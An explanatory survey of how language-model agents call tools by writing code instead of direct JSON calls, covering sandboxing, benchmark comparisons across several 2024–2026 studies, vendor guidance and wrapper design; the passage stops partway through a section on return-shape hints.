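# Language models that plan in code: search tools, stated reasons and reliability

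## How a model uses tools by writing code

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page, query a database or check today's exchange rate by itself, so developers connect it to software that detects requests in its output, carries them out and returns the results. A *tool* is an outside function that the model can request this way, such as a web search or a weather lookup. An *agent* is a model that works through a task using tools. It repeats a cycle called the *agent loop*, in which the model requests an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next.

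A model can request tools in two ways. In the older form, it names a single tool and fills in its inputs. In the newer form, it writes a short program that calls the tools as ordinary functions, and the software runs the program. Both forms reach the same tools, but the model handles the intermediate results in the older form, while the program handles them in the newer one. Much of the difference in cost and reliability comes from this.

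### Direct tool calls

Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describe what happens underneath the older form. A model emits its output as tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. Its developers also train it to emit a few special tokens that correspond to no text at all. One marks the start of a tool request, another marks the end, and between them the model writes a small structured record, usually in JSON, a plain notation for named values:

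```json
{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Austin, TX, USA"}}
```

In this example of a *direct tool call*, the surrounding software pauses the model at the end marker, reads the record and runs the weather tool. It then places the result (93 degrees Fahrenheit, sunny) between another pair of special tokens. The model processes this like any other input and continues writing.

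The *context* is all the text a model can see when it writes: its instructions, the question, its own earlier output and every tool result so far. Its size is limited, and providers charge by the token. A *model turn* is one stretch of writing, which ends when the model stops to wait for a tool or finishes its answer. After a direct call, the whole result enters the context, and the model needs another turn to act on it.

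### Code actions

In a *code action*, the model's request is a program. The tools have to exist inside that program somehow, and this is the job of the *wrapper*: a function signature and a description, which the model reads beforehand and which its program can call. A wrapper for a population lookup might look like this:

```python
def get_population(country: str) -> dict:
    """Latest official figure for one country.
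    Returns {"country": str, "population": int, "year": int}."""
```

The code behind the signature passes the request to whatever software holds the real tool, and the program waits for the result. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes how this works. Claude writes Python code, which runs in a container on Anthropic's side. When the code reaches a tool function, it pauses, and the developer's application receives a request that looks much like a direct tool call, with an extra field identifying the program that made it. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the program resumes. This can happen many times. The intermediate results stay in the program's variables, and only the final output enters Claude's context, once the program has finished.

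Code written by a model may be faulty or harmful, so it runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited powers. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a strict sandbox in which each program gets a fresh JavaScript runtime with no direct network access, no general file system and no memory of earlier programs. The program can reach outside systems only through tools that the developer has enabled. In Cloudflare's design, wrappers send every call to a supervising process that holds the access keys. Varda and Pai point out that the program cannot leak a key because it never handles one.

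Many developers require the model to write down a reason before it acts. A *thought field* is a named slot for that reason, either in the model's output or among a tool's inputs. The software may log the reason or show it to a user, but does not execute it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes software for running them, built a code-writing agent with a thought field. In its *CodeAgents + Structure* (2025), each step the model takes is a record with two parts, "thoughts" and "code".

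### One question through three interfaces

Suppose a user asks which three of these seven countries have the largest populations: Chile, Egypt, Kenya, Norway, Poland, Portugal and Vietnam. A current model could answer from memory, but the user wants the latest official figures, and the model has the `get_population` tool from above.

With direct calls, the model requests the record for Chile and stops until it comes back, then does the same for Egypt and each remaining country. After the seventh record, it takes an eighth turn to compare the figures and write the answer: Egypt, Vietnam, Kenya. By then the context contains all seven records, including the year and any other fields the tool returns, whether or not they were needed to answer the question.

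The amount of text the model reads grows faster than the list. Each turn includes everything that came before, so the model reads one record on the second turn, two on the third, and seven on the eighth. In total, it processes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 records to compare seven numbers. For *N* items the sum is *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which is already 210 for twenty items. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, as OpenAI does in the caching scheme described in its *Using GPT-6*, so the bill grows more slowly than the number of records processed.

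With a code action, the model writes this:

```python
countries = ["Chile", "Egypt", "Kenya", "Norway",
             "Poland", "Portugal", "Vietnam"]
population = {}
for c in countries:
    population[c] = get_population(c)["population"]
top = sorted(population, key=population.get, reverse=True)[:3]
print(top)
```

The software runs the program, which calls the tool seven times and returns one line containing three names. The model reads that line and writes its answer, having used two turns in total. The context gains the program itself, since the model wrote it, and the three names.

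In the third interface the model puts the same program inside a record:

```json
{"thoughts": "I need the population of all seven countries, then the top three.",
 "code": "countries = [\"Chile\", \"Egypt\", ...]\npopulation = {}\n..."}
```

The software extracts the "code" part, turns it back into ordinary lines and runs it. This again takes two turns, and the context holds one more sentence than before. The model also has to write the program as a JSON string, correctly encoding every line break and quotation mark.

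| Interface | Model turns | Tool runs | What enters the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct calls, one at a time | 8 | 7 | Seven requests, seven full records |
| Direct calls, all at once | 2 | 7 | Seven requests, seven full records |
| One program | 2 | 7 | The program, one line of output |
| Thoughts-and-code record | 2 | 7 | A sentence, the program, one line of output |

The second row of the table covers models that can issue several direct calls in one turn, as Hugging Face notes some can. The seven lookups do not depend on one another, so such a model can request them all together and needs no more turns than the program does. Compared with parallel calls, the program saves only context on this question. Comparisons that show code saving many turns often assume that calls are made one after another. For example, Anthropic describes a loop over regions as cutting the round trips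 from *N* to 1. This is the same comparison as eight turns against two here, except that it leaves out the closing turn in which the model writes its answer.

For seven small records that saving is trivial, and writing the program may well take more tokens than reading the records would have. The saving matters when results are large. Anthropic gives the example of checking whether any of twenty employees has overspent a budget. If the model calls the tools directly, thousands of expense lines pass through its context. A script can run the twenty lookups and return only the names of those over the limit, which reduces hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines. The script still runs the tools just as many times, and Anthropic counts each run toward a customer's rate limits.

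A drawback of the program, which the table leaves out, is that the populations never appeared in the model's context. If the tool had returned Egypt's population in thousands, the program would have dropped Egypt from the list, and nothing in the context would have shown the mistake. Printing the seven populations beside the names would use a few more tokens but let the model check them.

The example also favors code, because the tool returns a number under a known label. A web search returns paragraphs, so `["population"]` can't retrieve the number, and a person or a model has to read the text to find it.

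### A whole plan or one step at a time

The seven-country program is simple because no lookup needs the result of another. Suppose the user also wants today's weather in the capital of the most populous country. The model could add three lines:

```python
largest = max(population, key=population.get)
capital = get_capital(largest)
print(get_weather(capital))
```

Now each call's result is the input to the next, and the model has written all the calls without knowing which country will rank first or what `get_capital` will return. This is called *code-as-plan* because the model writes one program containing several dependent steps before it has seen any of their results. If `get_capital` returns a record instead of the plain name the model expected, the weather call gets the wrong type of input and the plan fails at its last line.

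Alternatively, the model can take a series of short code actions, reading each result before writing the next. It might call `get_population("Chile")`, print the result, and only then write the loop for the other six countries. It could print the winner, read it, and then look up the capital in a third program. This takes more turns, but the model can notice unexpected results along the way.

A plan in code can still branch, retry or stop early depending on the results. Anthropic gives the example of a script that checks a file's size and then fetches either the whole file or a summary. But the program can handle only the cases covered by rules the model wrote in advance. The model can't make a new judgment about a result until that result is in its context.

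Vendors use the word "plan" both for a single program that makes several calls and for a series of short programs written one at a time. Cloudflare's documentation page *Code Mode* has a section headed "Code as a plan", in which a single program makes calls that depend on one another and branches on earlier results. Carey's Cloudflare blog post, also titled *Code Mode*, calls the code a compact plan too, but its worked example proceeds in short steps. In that example, a server gives agents access to Cloudflare's whole programming interface, more than 2,500 operations, through two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, each of which takes a program as input. A user asks for protection against floods of hostile traffic. The model's first program filters the catalog of operations and returns ten candidates. The second inspects one of them to see which settings it accepts, the third lists the protections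 already in place, and the fourth fetches the details of two of those. The model reads the result of each program and uses it to write the next.

Agents seem to adopt this pattern without being told to. Writing about Pi, a coding agent he works on, Ronacher (2026) reports in *What is Codemode* that agents commonly probe five to ten items from a tool's response to see what they look like, then write a script to process the rest. This is one developer's observation from his own sessions, without a count, but it fits the reasoning in Hugging Face's *AI Agents That Can See the Future* that an agent that does not know what a tool returns has to write exploratory code, inspect the output and write more, while one that does know can write a complete program from the start. The wrapper's description of the result therefore partly determines which kind of program a model can sensibly write.

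An experiment in which the model reads results between programs doesn't show how well the same model would do if it had to commit to every step at the start.

### Where code actions came from

The idea comes from two lines of work, both from late 2022. In the first, models reasoned by writing programs. Word problems were then usually handled with chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its own steps before answering. Models often set up the steps correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write the steps as Python and left the calculating to an interpreter. For a question about how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each, the model writes `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` and a subtraction, but doesn't state the answer.

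On a standard set of grade-school math problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0 percent by writing programs, compared with 65.6 percent using chain-of-thought. The gap widened when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The model then solved 61.2 percent with programs and 23.1 percent with chain-of-thought. In 16 of 25 questions they examined in both versions, the model's reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, which suggests that arithmetic was the main weakness.

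In another of their tasks, the model was asked how many vegetables were in a list that also included chairs and fridges. The model still had to decide which items were vegetables and type them into the program, and the interpreter only added them up. The programs had no outside tools to call. Each ran once, at the end, although the researchers noted that one could run it piece by piece and feed the results back. The structure is code-as-plan in a pure form, but the conditions were easy because no web page or database could return anything unexpected.

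The written thought and the loop came from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between reasoning in words and acting. For questions about facts, the model had three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist. `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given string, and `finish` submitted an answer. In its written thoughts, the model typically broke the question into parts, picked a fact out of the last result or proposed a different search.

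Yao and colleagues define ReAct as enlarging the set of actions an agent can take, *A*, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *A* changes or queries the outside world and returns an observation. A thought from *L* only lengthens the context, from *c* to (*c*, thought), which influences what the model writes next. A modern thought field works the same way. On both factual tasks, ReAct did better than the same prompts without the thoughts.

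ReAct's actions were still single commands, one per step. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches in a system called CodeAct. In each round, the agent receives an observation, may reason in words, and then acts on its environment by writing Python. Whatever the code prints, including error messages, becomes the next observation. A single loop in the code can replace a separate JSON request for each input. Earlier researchers had already used model-written code to control robots and game characters, but Wang and colleagues argued that those systems struggled to adjust when something new came up. CodeAct was built for repeated rounds, so it belongs with the short actions, even though its programs can contain loops and chained calls. In its main test, which allowed up to ten rounds per task, it had the highest success rate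 for 12 of 17 models.

In November 2024, Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. After MCP spread, companies became interested in having models use tools by writing code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes developers whose agents had hundreds or thousands of tools, so that tool definitions and intermediate results took up much of the context. Varda and Pai addressed this by converting the tools into a typed programming interface and giving the model a single tool that runs code. The approach became known as "code mode", a name Ronacher credits to Cloudflare.

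### Where it runs in 2026

Anthropic offers code actions to developers as programmatic tool calling, in Python. Since February 2026, its web search and page-fetching tools have also automatically written and run code to filter results before they reach the context, according to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*. OpenAI added its version, in JavaScript, with the GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and the GPT-6 models support it too. Cloudflare includes Code Mode in its software kit for agents but still labeled it experimental in June. A July release, described in Cloudflare's *Agents SDK reduces MCP schema conversion* (2026), let other software run the model's programs without going through an AI toolkit. Hugging Face offers the approach in *smolagents*, a free, open-source Python library. Its main agent writes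 code, and a second agent makes conventional JSON calls for developers who prefer them.

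## Choosing between code and direct tool calls

Developers can choose an interface for each tool rather than for the whole system. OpenAI's and Anthropic's software both let them set whether the model may call a tool directly, from a program, or both ways. The practical question is therefore for which tasks and models writing code makes an agent more accurate or cheaper to run.

Experiments since 2024 have found that letting models call tools through code raised scores by more than 20 percentage points for some models and lowered them by nearly 58 for one. The results vary partly because of the models and partly because of how they were tested. The tests differed in whether the tools returned real data or nothing new, and in whether code replaced direct calls or was added alongside them.

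### Writing a correct call

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues asked 17 models for one tool call at a time, written as Python, as JSON or as a line of text in a fixed format. A single call has no use for loops or variables, so the test mostly measured how familiar each format was to the model. Python gave the best results for eight of the 17 models. Open models of the time were especially weak at JSON. For example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 38.1 percent of calls right in Python and 8.5 percent in JSON. But a GPT-4 version from November 2023, the strongest model in the group, got 82.7 percent right in JSON and 76.7 percent in Python. The researchers suspected that vendors had trained their closed models specifically on JSON calls.

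The second experiment used 82 harder tasks, on subjects such as finance and travel planning, that usually needed several calls to several tools. The same GPT-4 version solved 74.4 percent of them with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON, and it took about two fewer turns per task with code. Since this model wrote single calls better in JSON, code's advantage here probably came from looping, storing results and combining tools in one program.

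The result was less uniform than the count of 12 models out of 17 suggests. Two of the twelve were ties between formats, both for models that solved fewer than 5 percent of the tasks in any format. Claude Instant, a small model of the period, did worse with code (20.7 percent) than with JSON (31.7 percent). The JSON format allowed only one call per turn, which probably widened the gap in the number of turns.

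Vendors have since spent years training models on direct calls, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to current models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026, five from Anthropic and nine from OpenAI. The models attempted 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right inputs. In one condition, the model made direct calls in JSON through the vendor's own interface. In the other, it wrote a single Python script using wrappers the researchers had generated from the same function descriptions. A task counted as correct only if every required call appeared with the right inputs.

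Code matched or beat direct calls for 11 of the 14 models, but the average over all 14 was slightly lower with code (77.0 percent against 78.6) because three OpenAI models did much worse with it. GPT-4o fell by 26.9 points, GPT-5.4-mini by 24.3 and GPT-4.1 by 19.8. All three typed a backslash and the letter n where a line of the program should have ended. Those characters stand for a line break inside quoted text, but Python does not accept them between two lines of a program, so most scripts longer than one line crashed. Without these three models, code averages 82.3 percent and direct calls 78.0.

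Whether to leave these crashes out depends on what a developer can change. The script had to be passed inside a quoted shell command, which was itself an input to a direct call. Software that accepts the script as plain text, or repairs the stray characters before running it, might prevent most of the crashes. A better prompt might not, since the prompt already included an instruction to use real line breaks.

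Patel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a difference between older and newer generations of models, but the release dates fit this poorly. GPT-5.4-mini made the mistake even though it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5-nano, which didn't make it. So developers can't assume that a newer model will avoid the mistake, and have to test the one they intend to use.

Two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, gained the most from code, at 10.6 points each. Sol rose from 72.2 percent with direct JSON calls to 82.8 percent with code, and Terra rose from 73.5 to 84.1. These gains reflect oddly weak results with direct calls as much as strong results with code, since GPT-4o, which is almost two years older, scored 81.9 percent with direct calls. The five Claude models gained between 0 and 6.5 points. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so for most of these models the consistent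 direction of the change is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

Without training for it, small models can fail almost completely at calling tools through code. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses real tool servers, the larger version solved 12.4 percent of tasks with direct calls and 3.8 percent with code. The researchers then trained copies of the larger version on 860 practice tasks (215 tasks, each at four sizes). A copy that practiced writing programs solved 45.6 percent of MCP-Atlas tasks with code, while a copy that practiced direct calls solved 29.7 percent with direct calls.

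The program-trained copy was also better at direct calls, solving 41.6 percent, so it had learned something about using tools beyond the format. But the practice tasks suited programs. During the main stage of training, its success rate rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, while that of the copy limited to direct calls rose from 8 percent to 15 percent. The direct-call copy therefore had far fewer successes to learn from, which may explain part of the difference.

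### Many independent calls

To test how much a loop helps, Patel and colleagues gave 14 models 32 tasks that each needed between 7 and 48 independent calls in a single step. They report that code matched or beat direct calls for 13 of the models. Ten got every task right both ways, so most of the models didn't need the loop at these sizes. But GPT-5 became less accurate with direct calls once a task required more than 13, and code raised its score from 71.9 to 96.9 percent.

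The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, longer lists to look for a limit. With direct calls, it made every required request in tasks that needed up to 70 calls. It did so in 75 percent of the tasks that needed 72 calls and in none that needed 100. With code, it made every request at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 direct calls, so the limit near 70 is specific to Claude Sonnet 5, or perhaps to Anthropic's format for parallel requests. A developer could also stay below the limit by splitting the requests over two turns, which this test did not allow.

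Code started saving tokens at a smaller number of calls, about 26. Below that, it used more tokens than direct calls because the model had to read longer instructions before writing anything. Above that, writing out each request took more tokens than writing the loop. At 48 calls, direct calls used 5,097 tokens in total and code used 3,535. These tools returned almost nothing, though. With tools that return long records, code should start saving tokens at fewer calls.

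Some of the tasks also asked for a summary of the results, such as the three most populous countries on a list. Models often gave the right answer from memory without running the lookups, so Patel and colleagues scored the calls separately from the answers. Any test of an interface that relies on well-known facts would have the same problem, because a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the tool.

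### Calls that depend on earlier results

Patel and colleagues also tested code-as-plan on 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 dependent calls. In one task, the model has to compute the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then find the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. There is a tool for each step, but the tools in this study compute nothing and only return the inputs they receive, so the circumference tool returns the radius.

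The model got around this by working out the circumference itself. Its script called the first tool, ignored the output, computed 2 × π × 7 in ordinary Python and passed 43.98 to the second tool. The grader marked both calls as correct. This worked only because the model already knew the formula. It could not have filled in a warehouse's current stock, or the address of a page that a search had not yet found. The experiment measures whether a model can write out a long sequence of calls when it can supply every intermediate value from memory. A real plan also has to handle values that nobody could predict. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to tools whose output affects later calls.

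Even on these terms, code had no general advantage. Patel and colleagues report that code led by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten of the tasks had 13 or more. Across all the chains, direct calls averaged 87.9 percent and code 85.3. Code was better for six models and worse for seven, with one tie. GPT-4.1 again wrote broken line breaks, and its score of 40.4 percent with code, compared with 98.1 with direct calls, pulled down the code average. Without GPT-4.1, code averaged 88.8 percent and direct calls 87.1.

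The researchers also write that all five Claude models matched or beat their direct-call scores in every follow-up test, but their own chain results contradict this. With code, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.5 to 73.1 percent, a difference of eight tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 90.4 to 88.5, a difference of one. Anthropic does not offer programmatic calling for Haiku 4.5, so Patel and colleagues ran the scripts in their own software. Two newer Claude models improved, Sonnet 5 from 80.8 to 96.2 percent and Opus 4.8 from 80.8 to 94.2. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is just as new, fell from 96.2 to 90.4.

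Code was faster on the chains for 13 of the 14 models, often taking about half the time. The exception was GPT-5, which took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at length before writing its script. Part of the saving comes from the test ending each run as soon as the script finished, whereas a real agent needs another turn to read the output and answer the user.

Calling tools from code seems to bring no benefit when the tools return real data and the chain of calls is short. Anthropic tested programmatic calling on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves airline, retail and telecom customers and makes one or two calls in sequence per turn. The scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8 percent.

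Real tools also fail, and some servers return an error message as ordinary text without marking it as an error, so the program treats the message as data. Li and colleagues measured the effect of missed errors on LOCA-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on growing amounts of data. Their software normally converts a marked error into a Python exception, which stops the program unless the model has written code to handle it. When they switched this conversion off, the success rate of their trained 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38.3 to 34.5 percent.

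### Long tool lists and large results

Vendors often promote code as a remedy for agents with too many tools. Patel and colleagues tested this by giving the models 31 tasks twice, first with only the relevant tools and then with enough unrelated ones to make 128. Direct calls scored higher in both conditions, averaging 83.6 percent with only the relevant tools and 81.3 percent with 128, while code averaged 72.6 and 78.1 percent. Patel and colleagues emphasize the change between conditions, which was a 2.3-point loss for direct calls and a 5.5-point gain for code.

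Patel and colleagues suggest that the extra context helped some models identify the right function, which would be strange given that the added tools were irrelevant. Almost all of the rise comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, the three models that wrote broken line breaks in the main test. The last two columns below exclude them.

| Test by Patel and colleagues | Tasks | Direct, 14 models | Code, 14 models | Direct, 11 models | Code, 11 models |
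| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Independent calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Chains | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Relevant tools only | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| 128 tools | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 79.5% |

For the 11 models that could reliably write a script, the number of tools made little difference in either format. Code had no built-in advantage here, because the model had to read a description of every tool in both formats. Writing code doesn't reduce that reading unless the developer also finds a way to show the model fewer descriptions.

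Code has an advantage when tool results are large, because a program can keep them out of the model's context. Li and colleagues kept their practice tasks the same but enlarged the database behind them from 99 to 711 kilobytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, had eight attempts at each task. As the database grew, the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 95 to 42 percent with direct calls but stayed above 90 percent with programs.

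The second figure overstates how well code works, because the researchers kept only tasks that this same model had solved with programs at least once in eight attempts at every data size. Its later success with programs was therefore close to guaranteed. The decline with direct calls is more informative, since the instructions and logic of each task stayed the same while the volume of data grew. Anthropic reports a milder effect from an internal test of a project-management agent with 75 tools, where programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent and left accuracy unchanged.

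### Adding code to tasks that change data

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with tools that read and change a database. Its 323 tasks take place in simulated versions of three products from the Chinese company Tencent: a game, a music service and a meeting scheduler. In one task, the user wants to meet three colleagues, whom the agent must identify by department, office and length of service. The agent must then find the earliest hour when all four are free, book the smallest suitable room, add the meeting to everyone's calendar and create a group chat. The agent has about 25 to 33 tools for this, and they are its only access to the data. A grader compares the final database with the correct one and gives no credit if anything differs.

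Eleven models attempted every task three times using only direct calls, then three more times with an added tool that runs Python programs. These programs can call the other tools as functions. Average success rose from 54.6 to 63.9 percent, and every model improved. Grok 4.5 gained the least, 3.1 percentage points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the most, rising from 42.6 to 62.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8 to 81.1 percent and overtook Kimi K3, which had led with direct calls.

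Even without code, the models could send direct calls in parallel, and they averaged about four per turn. Adding code cut the average number of tool requests per task from 60.4 to 15.9, and the average number of turns from 14.9 to 9.9. The 15.9 requests exclude calls made inside programs, so the underlying software may have done just as much work, but much less text passed through the model. The cost per task fell by 75 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, from $3.40 to $0.83. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost less than three cents per task to begin with, it fell by 14 percent.

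The tasks lean toward work that programs do well. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them while exploring the databases with code and direct queries, and Zheng and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of three models that could also use both reached a matching result. The tested models could still make direct tool calls throughout, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding code as an option on computation-heavy tasks but provides no evidence for removing direct calls. On tasks where a model never chose to write a program, its accuracy and number of calls hardly changed.

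Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with judgment. Success rose by 10.6 points on tasks that involve filtering by several conditions, and by 7.6 points on tasks that depend on an exact threshold or limit. The conclusion is plausible, but a three-point gap is weak evidence for it, especially since the average task has nearly three of the six labels and the groups overlap heavily.

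Code also improved consistency, but no model succeeded in all three attempts on more than 68.7 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that figure, up from 50.8 percent without code. In one failed run, a user asked to mark a friend as a favorite, and Tencent's model Hy3 set the wrong field, recording that the friend had favorited the user. The model later checked the record and set the correct field, but never cleared the wrong one. Code would not prevent this kind of error, because the model had misunderstood what the field meant and could have made the same mistake in a program.

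Two more studies of agents on MCP servers found similar results. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) found that code did better than plain direct calls for two of three open models, on a measure that combines success, tokens and time. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler et al., 2026) found that code saved tokens and time but also created more openings for attack.

### Replacing an agent's other tools with code

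Coding agents can already run code, so the question is whether they need any other tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex come with dedicated tools for tasks such as editing files. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compares both agents' performance with three sets of tools: the usual set, a command line with read-only file browsing, and a single tool that executes Python and shell code. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.5.

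The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or training a small model, and on 100 repairs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. They attempted each task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the two alternatives.

| Agent | Tasks | Change in cost | Change in pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
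| Claude Code | Computation | −24.6% | 0.0 points |
| Codex | Computation | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Claude Code | Repairs | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points |
| Codex | Repairs | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

The agents solved about the same number of tasks whichever tools they had, and none of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant. The price did differ, and the two large savings remain under a simpler cost calculation that ignores the discounts for recently processed text.

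The two agents' results on the repairs diverged for two reasons. Without an editing tool, Claude Code had to write a script for every change to a file, and its output grew by 40 percent. Most of the extra cost came from runs that failed. On the 49 repairs that it usually solved with each of the three sets of tools, code-only runs cost 4.1 percent more, which is within the noise. Codex took about 18 turns per repair with or without code, but it read less with code because its programs printed less. The longest one percent of outputs ran to about 40,000 characters with its usual tools and about 17,000 with code.

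Yang and colleagues could not switch off Codex's editing tool, so they told the agent not to use it. An audit found four uses in the code-only runs, compared with 344 in the usual setup, so the instruction largely worked, although the audit could not detect edits made by other means. They tested only tools that work on local files, so an agent that searches the web or queries a company's systems may behave differently. The cost figures are also unlikely to be the same for a third agent, since Claude Code and Codex already produced different results on the same repairs.

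### When OpenAI recommends code

OpenAI advises developers to use programs for stages of work with predictable steps, where the code can return a smaller, structured result. It recommends direct calls when one call is enough, when the model has to judge each result afresh, or when the work needs a person's approval or must preserve citations. Its documentation applies this advice to six kinds of task, but the evidence from the experiments is uneven across them.

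| Kind of task | OpenAI's advice | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single lookup or action | Direct | Code used more tokens below about 26 calls when tools returned little (Patel and colleagues) |
| Several results to filter, combine or rank | Code, if it returns something smaller | All 11 models improved when they could also use code (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Dependent calls with predictable data | Code, with explicit limits and handling of failures | No general advantage on chains, and those tools returned no real data (Patel and colleagues) |
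| Search that adapts to what it finds, or judgments of meaning | Direct | Anthropic recommends code for search |
| Changes to data, or actions that need approval | Direct by default | Code improved accuracy on changes to data, without any approval step (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Final checks of citations or files | Direct, unless the program preserves and checks every item | Not tested in these experiments |

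The advice on filtering and combining results has the strongest support. The advice on dependent calls has the weakest, because the only experiment here focused on long chains let the models supply the intermediate values themselves. OpenAI's conditions for dependent calls, that the developer specify limits and what happens on failure, cover the situations that experiment left out.

Zheng and colleagues found that agents made more of the right changes to data when they could write programs. OpenAI's guidance addresses authorization rather than accuracy. A direct call gives a clear point at which someone can authorize the action. Even if a loop deletes the right forty records and a model making direct calls misses three, a person may still want to see the list before the loop runs.

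Anthropic lists search and retrieval among the best uses of programmatic calling and reports gains on search benchmarks, while OpenAI objects to using code for adaptive search. Both vendors see code as a poor fit when the model has to reason about each result before the next call, because the program can't skip that turn. They differ over how much of a search is routine filtering and how much requires the model to read the results.

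Studies of trained agents suggest a similar division between code and direct calls. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to bundle tool calls into blocks of code. They consider the method best suited to retrieval, filtering and calculation that need little intervention from the model. Li and colleagues tested their program-trained model in a web browser, where it often had to read the current page before choosing its next step. In that setting, 40.7 percent of its programs contained a single tool call and no other logic, which made them a more cumbersome form of direct call.

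OpenAI suggests starting with direct calls, then comparing both approaches on representative tasks, and setting a standard for answer quality before measuring the savings. It also says that, whatever the task, the model should call a tool directly if the developer doesn't know in advance what the tool will return, so that the model can look at the result before relying on it.

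## Describing tools so that generated code works

A model can write a complete program only if it knows what each tool returns, but tool descriptions written for direct calls often leave this out. Servers that follow the Model Context Protocol describe each tool's inputs, but they don't have to describe its output.

### A bare wrapper and a full one

This wrapper for a web search contains little more than a model needs to call it:

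```python
def web_search(query: str) -> dict | list:
    """Search the web."""
```

Suppose the tool returns a record that contains the list of results and a count of all matches:

```python
{"results": [{"title": "...", "url": "...", "snippet": "..."}, ...],
 "total": 48}
```

The return type allows for either a record or a list. Many search tools return a list, so the model guesses that this one does too:

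```python
hits = web_search("Vietnam population 2026")
print(hits[0]["url"])
```

Python looks for the key 0 in the record, finds none and stops with `KeyError: 0`. The message doesn't show that the result was a record, so the model may need another turn to print `hits`.

The crash at least reveals the mistake. If the program had counted the results with `len(hits)`, Python would have counted the record's two keys and returned 2 for every search. A program that flags claims with fewer than three sources would flag every claim without raising an error.

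A full wrapper removes the guess:

```python
def web_search(query: str, limit: int = 5) -> SearchPage:
    """Search the web. Returns short extracts, best match first.

    limit: 1 to 20.
    Returns a record, not a list:
      {"results": [{"title": str, "url": str, "snippet": str,
                    "published": str or None}],  # e.g. "2026-11-03"
       "total": int}  # all matches, including those not returned
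    "results" is an empty list if nothing matches.
    Raises ToolError with a reason, e.g. "rate limited, wait 30 s".
    """
```

The *return-shape hint* is the part that lists the keys and types and distinguishes a record from a list. `SearchPage` is a type with the same fields, which the developer defines elsewhere so that software can check programs against it. Some developers also add a thought field. The prompt then needs a few rules that apply to every program:

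```text
Programs run in Python. You may import json, re, math and datetime.
Network and file access are available only through the tools.
Only printed text comes back to you.
Variables do not carry over to the next program.
```

These rules differ between products, so a model can't write code the same way for all of them. Claude's programs have to print their results. In Pi, the coding agent Ronacher works on, programs are written in JavaScript and can't use the network, files or timers. They can return a value or pass text and images back through special functions.

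Claude's programs receive every tool result as a string and have to convert it, so Anthropic advises developers to document the JSON structure and field types. Its example of a database tool includes the sentence "Returns a list of rows as JSON objects."

If a tool's result takes longer than about four minutes to arrive, Claude's program gets a `TimeoutError`. If a tool returns its error message as unmarked text, a program that tries to parse it as JSON will crash with an invalid JSON error, which hides the real cause. The full wrapper above avoids this by turning such messages into a `ToolError`.

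### How much return-shape hints help

Rai measured the effect of the hints directly, using a simulated company with 42 mock tools on 12 servers for work such as billing, support, logs and calendars. Tasks included chains of lookups, totals over invoices and actions that depended on a condition. A program determined whether each task had succeeded by checking the final state of the simulated company, not the model's report of what it had done.

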